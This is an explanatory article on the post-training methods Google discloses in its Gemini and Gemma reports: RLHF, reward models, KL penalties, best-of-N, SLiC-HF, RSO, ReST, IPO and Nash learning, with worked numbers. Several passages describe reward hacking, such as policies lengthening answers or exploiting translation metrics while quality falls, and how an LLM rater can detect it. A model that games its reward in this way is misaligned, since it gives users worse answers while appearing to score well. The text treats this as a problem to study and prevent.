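# Google's published post-training methods in the Gemini and Gemma technical reports

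## Post-training and what a technical report discloses

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. It gains knowledge and fluency but does not yet reliably answer questions. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions, performs well at particular tasks such as coding, and declines harmful requests.

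Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, publish papers that propose and test new post-training methods, and technical reports on the models that Google releases. The papers explain their methods in full, while the reports cover whole products and give much less space to the training recipe. Readers who want to know which of these methods Google used in its models have to look for evidence in the reports, and the quality of that evidence varies a good deal.

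### The usual order of post-training

*Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, describes what was then the standard post-training sequence. Google's Gemini Team first collected prompts, the inputs a user might type, from vendors, licensed third parties and synthetic generation. It then trained the model on pairs of a prompt and a good response, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Human experts wrote some of these responses, and a model generated others, which a person sometimes revised. Next, human raters compared several responses to the same prompt, and the team used their judgements to train a reward model, which scores a response to a given prompt. The last step was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely.

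The Gemini Team uses RLHF after SFT because, for many capabilities, people find it easier to judge which response is better than to write an ideal one. To measure what RLHF added in one case, the team had raters compare two versions of a Gemini Pro model, one with SFT alone and one with SFT and RLHF, on image-understanding prompts that Google chose. On a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, where zero means no preference, raters favored the RLHF version by a modest 0.223 ± 0.06.

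### From comparisons to rewards

Raters supply comparisons, but reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let r(A) and r(B) be the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

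If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 would pick A. Rewards of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference between them. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a score of 2 can mean different things on different prompts.

Training uses the formula to fit the rewards to the raters' choices. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so a surprising choice changes the two rewards more than an expected one. Over many thousands of comparisons, the rewards come to predict the raters' choices fairly well. The Gemini Team gives no formula and writes only that it trains reward models to match human preferences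 as closely as possible. That it used Bradley–Terry is only a reasonable guess based on common practice.

### The RLHF objective

The model in training goes by the name of policy, because it amounts to a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. Write π for the policy and π_ref for a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT. The standard RLHF objective is to choose π so as to maximise

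expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses y that the policy produces. The divergence is zero when the policy and reference are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how strong the penalty is.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one half, and β is 0.5.

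| Policy's probability of A | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.717 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.653 |

Always giving the better response, A, earns the most reward but not the highest objective, because raising A's probability from 0.88 to 1 adds more to the KL penalty than to the reward. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward / β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here that multiplies A's probability by exp(2), about 7.4, and B's by 1, which gives A a probability of 0.88 after rescaling. With β at 0.1, A's probability is above 0.9999 and the penalty has little effect.

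The Gemini Team describes RLHF without giving the objective, the value of β, or the name of the optimisation algorithm. These are among the first things another laboratory would need to repeat the work.

### Reward hacking and best-of-N sampling

The KL penalty is used because a reward model only approximates human judgement. Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises but what it was meant to measure does not improve. For example, if raters slightly favoured longer answers, the reward model may reward length itself, and reinforcement learning will then lengthen answers well past the point where anyone likes them better. The problem tends to grow during training because the policy moves towards kinds of text that raters never compared, where the reward model's scores are close to guesses.

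A KL penalty is an imprecise remedy because it limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. The Gemini Team describes another remedy, a loop in which reinforcement learning "continually pushes the boundaries" of the reward model while the team collects new data to correct it. Google researchers later proposed averaging reward models (WARM) and policies (WARP), partly to address the same problem.

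A reward model can also improve responses without further training of the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. If a model gives a good response 30% of the time, and the reward model always recognises one, then the best of four is good 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴) and the best of sixteen more than 99%. Real reward models make mistakes, and a larger N makes it more likely that the system will select a bad response that was scored too highly, so best-of-N is also open to reward hacking. It stays fairly close to the original model, with a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 for four samples and 1.84 for sixteen. However, the policy has to generate N responses for every answer. Best-of-N distillation (BOND) aims to avoid this by training the policy to match the results of best-of-N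 with a single response.

It is hard to tell whether Google's products use best-of-N when they answer users. *Gemini* mentions that the system around the consumer models handles the "filtering, ranking, and streaming" of responses. Ranking could well mean picking among several candidates, but the paper does not explain it.

### Two families of models

Gemini, Google's main line of models, is a commercial product, and Google does not release its parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. The first generation came in three sizes, Ultra, Pro and Nano. The Gemini Team post-trained two variants, one for the chat service formerly called Bard and one for developers who use the models through an application programming interface (API). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) still lists an app, Google's own services and the API as the distribution channels, all under Google's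 terms of use.

Gemma is the smaller family, and Google publishes its weights, or parameters, so anyone can download a Gemma model, run it and train it further. The first two models had 2 and 7 billion parameters, and Google built them from the research and technology behind Gemini. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) introduces the newest generation, which ranges from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. Google DeepMind distributes these models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in both pre-trained and instruction-tuned form, so outsiders can compare a model before and after post-training.

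People outside Google still cannot work out the training method from Gemma's weights. If developers average several sets of parameters, for example, the resulting model has a single set, much like any other model. Outsiders therefore depend on what Google writes about its methods, for Gemma nearly as much as for Gemini. Because the two families share ancestry, what Google discloses about Gemma is a fair hint about Gemini. But the families differ greatly in size and purpose, and a method that suits a small model with a larger one to learn from may not suit Google's largest model.

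### Papers, reports and model cards

Researchers write a methods paper to propose a technique and persuade other researchers that it works. They define the technique exactly, compare it with alternatives, and usually vary one component at a time to see which parts matter. They do not normally say whether a product uses it, and they may test it on models much smaller than the ones a company sells.

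The team that builds a model family writes a technical report to introduce the family and show how well it performs. The author lists are long; the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* names more than seventy core contributors and a much longer list of others. *Gemini* covers architecture, training hardware, pre-training data, evaluation, post-training and responsible deployment. Its general account of post-training methods takes up about a page, while its benchmark results take up many. There, the Gemini Team describes the kinds of data it collected and the kinds of sources it used, but gives no quantities.

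Model cards are shorter still. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of them, defines them as "simple, structured overviews of how an advanced AI model was designed and evaluated". Google DeepMind writes them for developers and other users who need to know a model's limits, safety results and permitted uses, and updates them as the model changes. The card for Gemini 3 Pro is eight pages long. In it, Google DeepMind cites eight papers for one feature of the architecture, mixture-of-experts layers, which activate only part of the model for each piece of text. For post-training, it lists supervised fine-tuning and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" and cites no papers for either.

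### Four grades of trace

A published method can leave a stronger or weaker trace in a model's documents, and four grades are enough to sort the cases.

The strongest grade is the *credited method*, where the developers state that they used a technique and cite a paper for it. The method need not come from Google. *Gemini* reports an RLHF stage and cites a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, a rival laboratory.

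A report may also cite a paper for something other than its training method. The Gemini Team cites Cobbe and colleagues (2021) for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems on which Gemini Ultra scored 94.4%. In the same paper, Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to judge solutions, sampled many solutions to each problem and kept the highest-scoring one, which is a form of best-of-N. Someone who only searched the reference list might conclude that Google had used this method, but the report cites the paper for the test problems.

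In an *uncredited description*, developers say they used a certain kind of technique but give no name or paper that would identify it. For example, Google writes in the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* that it trained this version of Gemini, built for long reasoning, with "novel reinforcement learning techniques" suited to multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. Outsiders can't tell whether any of these techniques appears in a published paper.

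The last grade, *absent*, applies to a method that the document does not name, cite or describe. BOND, WARM and WARP are absent from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*.

Even the top grades have limits as evidence. Researchers cite papers for benchmarks, background and shared aims. The Gemini Team cites two papers when it writes that its recipes balance creativity, factuality and safety, but that sentence alone doesn't show whether the team borrowed anything from either paper's training procedure. A statement that a method was used is much better evidence, but it comes from the developer, and outsiders have no training logs to check it against. It may also apply to only some models in a family. For image understanding, the Gemini Team reports results of SFT plus RLHF for its chat models and of SFT for its developer models, so a method credited to "Gemini" may not have been used for every Gemini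 model.

A method's absence from a report is even weaker evidence about whether Google used it. The Gemini 3 Pro card cites no work on post-training, but Google DeepMind certainly used some methods, so the omission reflects how much the company chose to write down. A company that sells access to a model has an obvious reason to keep its methods from competitors, though the card does not give this as Google's reason. A report from 2023 also cannot cite a paper from 2024, even if the company was already using the technique. And a team may refer back to an earlier report instead of repeating it, so a method missing from the text could still have been used.

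When developers are otherwise forthcoming, leaving out a method is some evidence that they didn't use it. If a team names three of its post-training methods with their papers but omits a fourth that colleagues published in the same year, a fairly natural explanation is that the team didn't use it. Readers can infer almost nothing from the absence of a particular method if the team names none.

### The reports and their dates

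Google's technical reports alternate between the Gemini and Gemma families. *Gemini* was followed by reports on Gemini 1.5 and the first three generations of Gemma, and then by the Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which also covers the earlier Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite. The main Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models have model cards but apparently no technical reports. A model's card and report can also come out months apart. Google DeepMind dates its Gemma 4 card 2 April 2026, about three months before the report. The months below come from the public preprint for reports and from Google DeepMind's own list for cards.

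| Models | Family | Document | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | Gemini | Technical report | December 2023 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Gemini | Technical report | Early 2024 |
| Gemma 1 | Gemma | Technical report | Early 2024 |
| Gemma 2 | Gemma | Technical report | August 2024 |
| Gemma 3 | Gemma | Technical report | March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Gemini | Technical report | July 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini | Model card | November 2025 |
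| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini | Model card | February 2026 |
| Gemma 4 | Gemma | Technical report | July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini | Model card | October 2026 (latest update) |

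## Google's preference-tuning papers of 2023

Before Google published the first Gemini report in December 2023, its researchers had posted several papers on training models from human comparisons. Many of these papers were responses to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. In PPO, the policy writes a batch of responses, the responses are scored, and the policy is adjusted before the cycle repeats. Besides the policy, PPO uses a reward model, a frozen reference model and a value model, which predicts the final reward from a partly written response. Because each adjustment changes the policy, the system has to write new responses before the next adjustment.

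Google researchers also published on-policy distillation that year, but that method learns from a larger model's probabilities and not from preferences.

### Training on ranked pairs

In May 2023, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues proposed *SLiC-HF* (2023), short for sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback, as a replacement for PPO. Their method trains the policy on pairs of responses, one better (y⁺) and one worse (y⁻), and requires the policy to give the better one a clearly higher probability. The loss for a pair is

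max(0, δ − log P(y⁺) + log P(y⁻)) − λ log P(y_ref)

The first term is a ranking loss with a margin δ, which the team set to 1. The second term, weighted by λ, rewards the policy for keeping a reference response likely. It serves the same purpose as the KL penalty but doesn't require a second copy of the SFT model in memory.

Suppose that the policy at first finds the worse of two summaries more likely. The numbers below are invented, but the first term behaves like this as training goes on:

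| Stage | log P(better) | log P(worse) | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −41.0 | −40.2 | 1.8 |
| Partway | −40.3 | −40.9 | 0.4 |
| Later | −40.0 | −41.2 | 0 |

Training raises the log-probability of the better summary and lowers that of the worse one until they differ by 1, which makes the better summary about 2.7 times as likely. After that, the ranking loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. The loss uses only which summary the raters preferred, not how strongly they preferred it. The ranking loss could also fall if both log-probabilities dropped, as long as the worse summary's dropped faster, which is one reason for the second term.

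In the "direct" version, Zhao and colleagues took the pairs from existing human comparisons of other models' outputs. In the "sample-rank" version, they sampled eight responses to each prompt from the SFT model and made pairs by running a small knockout tournament. Each match was decided by a ranking model, which takes two responses together and picks one. It agreed with human raters on 73.2% of held-out comparisons, against 71.3% for a reward model that scored each response alone.

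The team tested both versions on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries by the people who posted them. The policy was a 770-million-parameter version of T5, Google's openly released family of language models, and the ranking model was an 11-billion-parameter T5. The SFT model's summaries beat the human-written ones 45% of the time, according to the ranking model. More supervised training on the best of eight samples raised this to 65%, and SLiC-HF raised it to 83% in the direct version and 86% in the sample-rank version.

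These percentages probably overstate how good the sample-rank version is, since the same ranking model had labelled its training pairs. The human tests are better evidence. Raters who saw four summaries of each of 100 posts chose the SLiC-HF one as best 73% of the time. In a separate test, raters preferred SLiC-HF to a 6-billion-parameter PPO model from OpenAI by 66% to 34%. SLiC-HF's summaries were somewhat longer, though. Among summaries of similar length, the two systems did about equally well, which is still a good result for SLiC-HF because its policy had about an eighth as many parameters.

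### Drawing pairs from a better policy

SLiC-HF learns from whatever pairs it is given, and it isn't obvious which pairs are best. Liu, Zhao and colleagues addressed this problem in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (September 2023). They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues had published a few months earlier.

DPO turns around the formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective, which then gives a response's reward as β × log(π / π_ref), plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. A policy therefore implies its own rewards, and DPO can fit it to human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula and no separate reward model. For a preferred response A and a rejected response B, let

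h = log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B))

The quantity h is how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred response, A, on a log scale. DPO's loss, −log(1 / (1 + exp(−βh))), keeps falling as h grows.

Liu and colleagues argued that comparisons between responses drawn from the best policy would be ideal for estimating it. In practice, DPO uses comparisons of text from other models, and SLiC-HF's sample-rank version uses text from the SFT model. Researchers cannot sample directly from the best policy before training it, but they can approximate its samples with rejection sampling, a standard statistical technique.

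The team's method, RSO, first has the SFT model write 64 candidates for a prompt and gives each one a reward r. It then accepts each candidate with probability

exp((r − r_max) / β)

where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. It continues until it has eight, pairs them up, and uses the ranking model to decide the winner of each pair. The policy then trains on these labelled pairs, with DPO's loss or a version of SLiC's.

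Return to the earlier example of two equally likely responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and β at 0.5. In 1,000 draws there are about 500 of each. Rejection sampling accepts every A, because exp(0) is 1, and accepts B with probability exp(−2), or 0.135, which leaves about 68. A makes up 500 of the 568 accepted responses, or 88%, exactly its share under the best policy for that β. (The actual algorithm accepts each distinct response only once, which matters little with long text, where two samples are hardly ever identical.)

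The ranking model also supplied the rewards. The team used it to compare each candidate with a randomly chosen response from the SFT model, then inverted the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the model's probability p that the candidate was better into a reward of log(p / (1 − p)).

In this scheme, β controls how much the selection relies on the reward. As β approaches zero, only the highest-scoring candidates are kept, which is best-of-N sampling. With a very large β, nearly all candidates are kept, so the pairs come from the SFT model's outputs with almost no filtering. The team tried four values from 0 to 5 on TL;DR, and 0.5 worked best, ahead of pure best-of-N (β = 0).

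The experiments used the same sizes of T5 as SLiC-HF and two datasets, TL;DR and conversations that Anthropic had collected to train a helpful assistant. PaLM 2, a much larger Google model, judged how often each policy's response beat the dataset's target response. Human raters separately picked the best of three responses, one from each way of obtaining pairs. All the policies below were trained with DPO's loss.

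| Source of training pairs | Summaries: PaLM 2 win rate | Summaries: raters' choice | Dialogue: PaLM 2 win rate | Dialogue: raters' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human comparisons (DPO) | 67.7% | 21% | 24.0% | 15% |
| SFT model's samples | 69.0% | 10% | 39.6% | 22% |
| Rejection sampling (RSO) | 71.9% | 48% | 41.0% | 31% |

RSO came first in every column. On dialogue, most of the gain in PaLM 2's ratings came from using the SFT model's own samples, and rejection sampling added less than a point and a half. The human raters saw a larger benefit from rejection sampling, especially on summaries. Training on all 64 samples with a full tournament scored 71.1% on summaries, nearly as good as RSO, but it needed 63 labelled pairs per prompt, compared with four for RSO.

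### Sampling and filtering

In August 2023, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues had described a plainer use of a model's own samples in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023). They wanted to avoid PPO's constant demand for new responses without being limited to a fixed dataset. ReST alternates between two steps:

1. **Grow.** The policy writes many responses to each input, a reward model scores them, and they join the original training data.
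2. **Improve.** The team discards every example below a reward threshold and trains the policy on the rest. It repeats this several times on the same data with a rising threshold, for example 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The improved policy then generates the data for the next Grow step. Generating responses takes the most computation, so ReST reuses them over several rounds of training. Gulcehre and colleagues tried several reinforcement learning losses for the Improve step and found that ordinary supervised training worked best.

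"Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling" tested ReST on machine translation, where good automatic scorers already existed. On a German–English benchmark, the supervised model had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. One Grow step and four Improve steps raised this to 77.8, and a second Grow step with three Improve steps raised it to 83.1. PPO reached 71.6 with 24 million distinct samples, compared with 16 million for the first ReST result and 32 million for the second. The rewards came from the same kind of scorer that had filtered the training data, but human raters also judged ReST's translations better than the supervised model's.

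ReST did much worse in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A single round with a threshold of 0.7 won only 34% of comparisons judged by PaLM 2 on summaries and 16% on dialogue, below DPO on both. The trial was limited, since ReST's gains in translation came from repeated filtering, but it is a reason to doubt that those gains carry over to chat. In December, *Beyond Human Data* (2023) introduced ReST-EM, a simplified version for maths and code.

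Other companies besides Google also filtered a model's samples and trained on the best ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls this general approach "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in preference training, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta projects that used it. A report that mentioned only training on filtered samples would therefore be weak evidence that a model was trained with ReST specifically.

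### Doubts about a single score

SLiC-HF, RSO and ReST changed how a policy learns from preferences, but two Google DeepMind papers questioned the Bradley–Terry model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, October 2023) examined what happens when every recorded comparison favours the same response.

If 80% of people prefer A to B and the dataset contains three comparisons of them, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that all three favour A. The Bradley–Terry model can only match this observed 100% preference with an infinite difference in reward, so the best policy under DPO never gives B, however strong the KL penalty is. This is normal in practice because many real datasets have just one comparison per pair, which always gives an observed preference of 100%.

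Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wrote a general objective in which the policy maximises any chosen increasing function of the win probability, minus a KL penalty with strength τ. If that function is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the objective has the same best policy as RLHF and DPO. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to its log-odds, but going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. Log-odds have no upper limit, so these gains can outweigh the penalty. They proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses the plain probability instead. Because this can never exceed 1, the penalty always has some effect.

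When training on recorded pairs, IPO minimizes the squared difference between h and a target of 1 / (2τ), which is 1 when τ is 0.5. The table compares this loss with the DPO loss at β = 1 and with Liu and colleagues' adaptation of the SLiC ranking loss, which uses h, at a margin of 1.

| Shift towards the preferred response (h) | SLiC, adapted | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
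| 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.01 | 16 |

SLiC's loss stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses once it reaches the margin, DPO's always leaves a small incentive to widen it, and IPO's pulls the policy back if the gap grows too large. If A and B started out equally likely and A is preferred, IPO's target gives A a probability of 73%. Tang (2024), also at Google DeepMind, later plotted all three losses as functions of this gap. The IPO team proved that its loss has a single best policy. In the original experiments, which involved no language model, IPO did better than DPO on small artificial choice problems.

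Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, objected to scalar rewards for a different reason: a population's preferences can form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. For example, a population might prefer response 2 to response 1, response 1 to response 3, and response 3 to response 2, each by two to one. This can happen even if each person is consistent, when groups of people care about different comparisons. The team gave a similar example in which a slight change in the size of the groups can make standard RLHF switch from always giving one response to always giving another.

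They replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The goal is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. For the cycle above, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) attributes an earlier version of this idea to Wang and colleagues.

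To approach the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues had the current policy write one response and an opponent write another. The reward was the preference model's probability that the policy's response would win. In their main algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the SFT model. On TL;DR, with PaLM 2 as judge, a version that gave the SFT model one-eighth weight beat an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. A policy trained against an exact copy of itself won 48.9% of the time, and one trained only against the SFT model won 14.8%. Munos and colleagues did not present this as proof that Nash learning beats RLHF, since the two approaches depended on different learned judges and the settings had not been closely tuned.

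### Simpler and more stable than RLHF?

Summarisation was the usual test in the five papers, but ReST's experiments were on translation and IPO's used no text at all. SLiC-HF and RSO used policies of 770 million and 11 billion parameters. None of the teams says in its paper that Google used the method in a product. The closest link to a product is one of ReST's translation test sets, an internal Google benchmark of web text.

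SLiC-HF has the best support for its claim to be simpler than RLHF. Zhao and colleagues calculated that PPO, as OpenAI had run it, held four models of equal size in memory during training, while SLiC-HF needed only the policy. SLiC-HF's samples can also all be generated in advance and in parallel. The memory comparison excludes the 11-billion-parameter ranking model, which the team had to train first, and they never ran PPO themselves to compare training times. They only conjectured that SLiC-HF was more stable. The direct version, which is the simplest, had a stability problem. Its summaries kept getting longer as training continued, so the team had to pick a good intermediate checkpoint. The sample-rank version converged reliably.

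Liu and colleagues described RLHF as unstable and their own method, RSO, as simple, but their main experiments compared RSO with DPO, SLiC and ReST, not with PPO. RSO avoids PPO's training loop but takes more work than DPO because it needs a ranking model, 64 samples per prompt and a choice of β.

"Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling" describes its method as "simple, stable" and easy to tune. ReST is simple in that a developer only has to sample, score, filter and fine-tune, although the right number of Improve steps varied between datasets. In support of stability, the paper reports that when two other translation metrics were used as rewards, PPO quickly learned to exploit them and its translations got worse. ReST's separate steps at least let people inspect the data for such problems before training on it.

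*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, which introduced IPO, criticizes DPO and partly defends standard RLHF. In standard RLHF, the trained reward model gives finite rewards even when preferences are extreme, which limits their effect on the policy. DPO leaves out the reward model and loses that protection. Nash learning is more complex than DPO or IPO because it keeps reinforcement learning and adds an opponent. Its basic self-play form is equivalent to running IPO on fresh samples, and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identified a possible stability limitation in that form.

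SLiC-HF's memory saving grows with the size of the policy, so it would have been attractive to a team training a model as large as Gemini Ultra. The evidence on quality was less encouraging, as RSO's lead over DPO on summaries shrank from four percentage points to one when Liu and colleagues moved from the 770-million-parameter policy to the 11-billion-parameter one. Its lead on dialogue stayed at about 17 points.

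## Gemma 1 and 1.1, and an unnamed reinforcement learning algorithm

Google released the first Gemma models on 21 February 2024, according to Google's *Gemma releases* (2024), and updated the chat versions to Gemma 1.1 in April. The Gemma Team's technical report on both versions, *Gemma* (2024), cites none of the papers on SLiC-HF, RSO, ReST, IPO and Nash learning that Google researchers had published the year before. The team used RLHF with a separate reward model. It named its reinforcement learning algorithm in the first preprint, in March, but the revision that covers Gemma 1.1 replaces the name with the word "novel".

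### A language model as judge of the training data

The Gemma Team began with SFT on English text, using prompts and responses from people and models. It removed duplicates and synthetic examples that contained personal information, toxic output or mistaken claims about the model's identity. It also included examples that teach a model to hedge, refuse, or attribute its answer to the text in the prompt. These examples improved factuality scores without lowering other scores.

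To choose between possible mixtures of data, the team compared the models that they produced:

1. The model under test and a baseline model each answered a set of prompts kept out of training. Different sets covered instruction following, factuality, creativity and safety.
2. The team shuffled each pair of responses, so that the order would not give away which model wrote which.
3. A larger language model judged which response was better. To bring its choices closer to people's, the team used techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, scoring rubrics and written principles.

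Comparing many mixtures this way takes little effort, but the winning mixture may fit the judge's preferences better than people's. The team does not name the judge, say how often its choices matched those of human raters, or give the final data proportions.

The Gemma team trained the reward model by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to human comparisons, "similarly to Gemini". The Gemini Team had not named Bradley–Terry in its own report, so this phrase is the best evidence that Gemini's reward models used it too. However, "similarly" might refer only to training a reward model on comparisons.

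### REINFORCE with a KL penalty

According to the first version of the report, the Gemma Team trained the policy with a variant of REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992, and a KL penalty towards the SFT model. The AI newsletter Interconnects also listed REINFORCE, the KL penalty and "a larger reward model" in its summary of the release. However, the revised report gives no size for the reward model and uses similar words only for the judge.

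With a KL penalty, one REINFORCE update goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a response y to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores it, and the system subtracts the penalty for that response. The adjusted reward is R(y) = r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).
3. The system subtracts a baseline b, an estimate of the usual adjusted reward. The difference, R(y) − b, is the advantage.
4. The system changes the policy's parameters in proportion to (R(y) − b) × ∇log π(y), where ∇log π(y) is the direction that raises the log-probability of y fastest.

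The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The original algorithm works without a baseline, but Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero. If two responses had rewards of 12 and 11, an update without a baseline would raise the probability of whichever one the policy sampled. The better response would still gain probability on average, but only after many noisy updates.

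PPO gets its baseline from its value model. For this kind of update, *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) used the average for the other responses in the batch as its baseline. It also cited experiments in which REINFORCE with a sampled baseline did better than PPO. The Gemma Team may have done something similar, but it did not describe its baseline or explain how its variant differed from the original REINFORCE.

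In the earlier example, two responses are equally likely, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and β is 0.5. Suppose the policy has a single parameter θ, the log-odds of A, which starts at zero, and the first batch contains one A and one B. The policy still matches the reference, so there is no penalty and the adjusted rewards are 1 and 0. Each response's adjusted reward serves as the other's baseline, so the advantages are +1 for A and −1 for B.

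A small increase in θ raises log π(A) at a rate of 0.5 and lowers log π(B) at the same rate. Both samples therefore push θ up, A by 1 × 0.5 and B by −1 × −0.5. With a step size of 0.5, θ rises to 0.25 and A's probability rises from 50% to 56%. A second batch of one A and one B would raise that probability to about 62%.

The penalty starts to matter as the policy moves away from the reference:

| Policy's probability of A | Adjusted reward of A | Adjusted reward of B | Usual effect of an update |
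|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | A becomes more likely |
| 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.26 | A becomes more likely |
| 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.72 | No change |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.15 | A becomes less likely |

Training settles at 0.88, the best policy for this β. The calculation is the same for a language model, which has billions of parameters instead of one.

Neither version of the report gives the value of β or states whether it stayed fixed. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes an early method that raised β when the policy drifted too far from the reference and lowered it when the policy stayed too close. Developers later went back to a small fixed β or, in many recipes for training reasoning with verifiable rewards, dropped the penalty.

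### A second judge during reinforcement learning

During RLHF, the Gemma Team again used a high-capacity language model as an automatic rater, this time to compare the policy's responses with those of baseline models. The team used the results to tune the run's settings and limit reward hacking.

Invented numbers show how such a check can work:

| Point in training | Average reward | Rater's win rate over the baseline |
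|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.2 | 54% |
| Middle | 1.9 | 61% |
| Late | 2.6 | 57% |

The late policy has the highest reward, but the rater prefers the middle one. The rater's preference fell from 61% to 57% while the reward kept rising, which is a sign of reward hacking. A team could respond by stopping earlier, raising β or collecting new comparisons. The Gemma Team does not say which of these it did, if any.

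The rater can only catch mistakes that it doesn't share with the reward model. If both favoured long answers, for example, the rater would miss the problem. The team also used this kind of judge to choose the SFT data, so the same bias could enter at both stages. This makes the later tests with human raters more valuable.

### What the revision removed

The two versions of *Gemma* differ in these ways:

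| | First version, March 2024 | Revised version, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A variant of REINFORCE | "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm" |
| Paper cited for it | Williams (1992) | None |
| KL penalty | Towards the SFT model | Not mentioned |
| Training recipes, compared with Gemini's | Similar | "inspired by" Gemini |
| Main human results | Gemma 1.0 | Gemma 1.1, with 1.0 in an appendix |

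The revision replaced the credited method with a description of a new algorithm that credits no source. The old sentence would have been wrong for Gemma 1.1, which used the new algorithm. But the team kept the 1.0 results in an appendix while removing all mention of the 1.0 algorithm, so someone who read only the current version could easily conclude that the novel algorithm had trained both models. One paragraph in the current version also quotes the 1.0 win rates but points to a table of the 1.1 results.

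The team may have made the deletion only to shorten its account, so it does not show that Gemma 1.1 was trained without a KL penalty. The team does not explain why it withheld the new algorithm's name, but BOND, published that July, is the obvious candidate. The change from "similar" to "inspired by" makes Gemma slightly weaker evidence of Gemini's recipe.

### What Google claimed for Gemma 1.1

Warkentin and Fine (2024) announced Gemma 1.1 for Google on 9 April in *Gemma Family Expands with Models Tailored for Developers and Researchers*. They mentioned performance improvements, bug fixes and more flexible terms, but no training method. In the model card, *gemma 1.1 2b it*, Google credits "a novel RLHF method" with substantial gains in quality, coding, factuality, instruction following and multi-turn conversation.

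The card has little evidence for these gains. Its table of coding, maths and knowledge benchmarks covers the pre-trained models, which RLHF does not change. It does compare the two chat versions on safety and bias tests, including TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The 7B model's TruthfulQA score appears to rise from 31.81 to 45.34. However, the appendix to *Gemma* lists 31.81 for the 2B model and 44.84 for the 7B model, which would mean the 7B model barely improved. One of the two documents must have the columns swapped.

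On BBQ, a test of reliance on social stereotypes, the 7B model's score fell from 92.54 to 86.06 on questions that lack the information needed to answer them, and rose from 71.99 to 85.08 on questions that include it. A model that had become more likely to give a definite answer would produce this pattern.

### Human comparisons with Mistral 7B

The better evidence comes from the Gemma Team's human raters, who compared each Gemma model with Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. The team used about 1,000 prompts for instruction following, including creative writing and coding, and about 400 for basic safety. A tie counts as half a win, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

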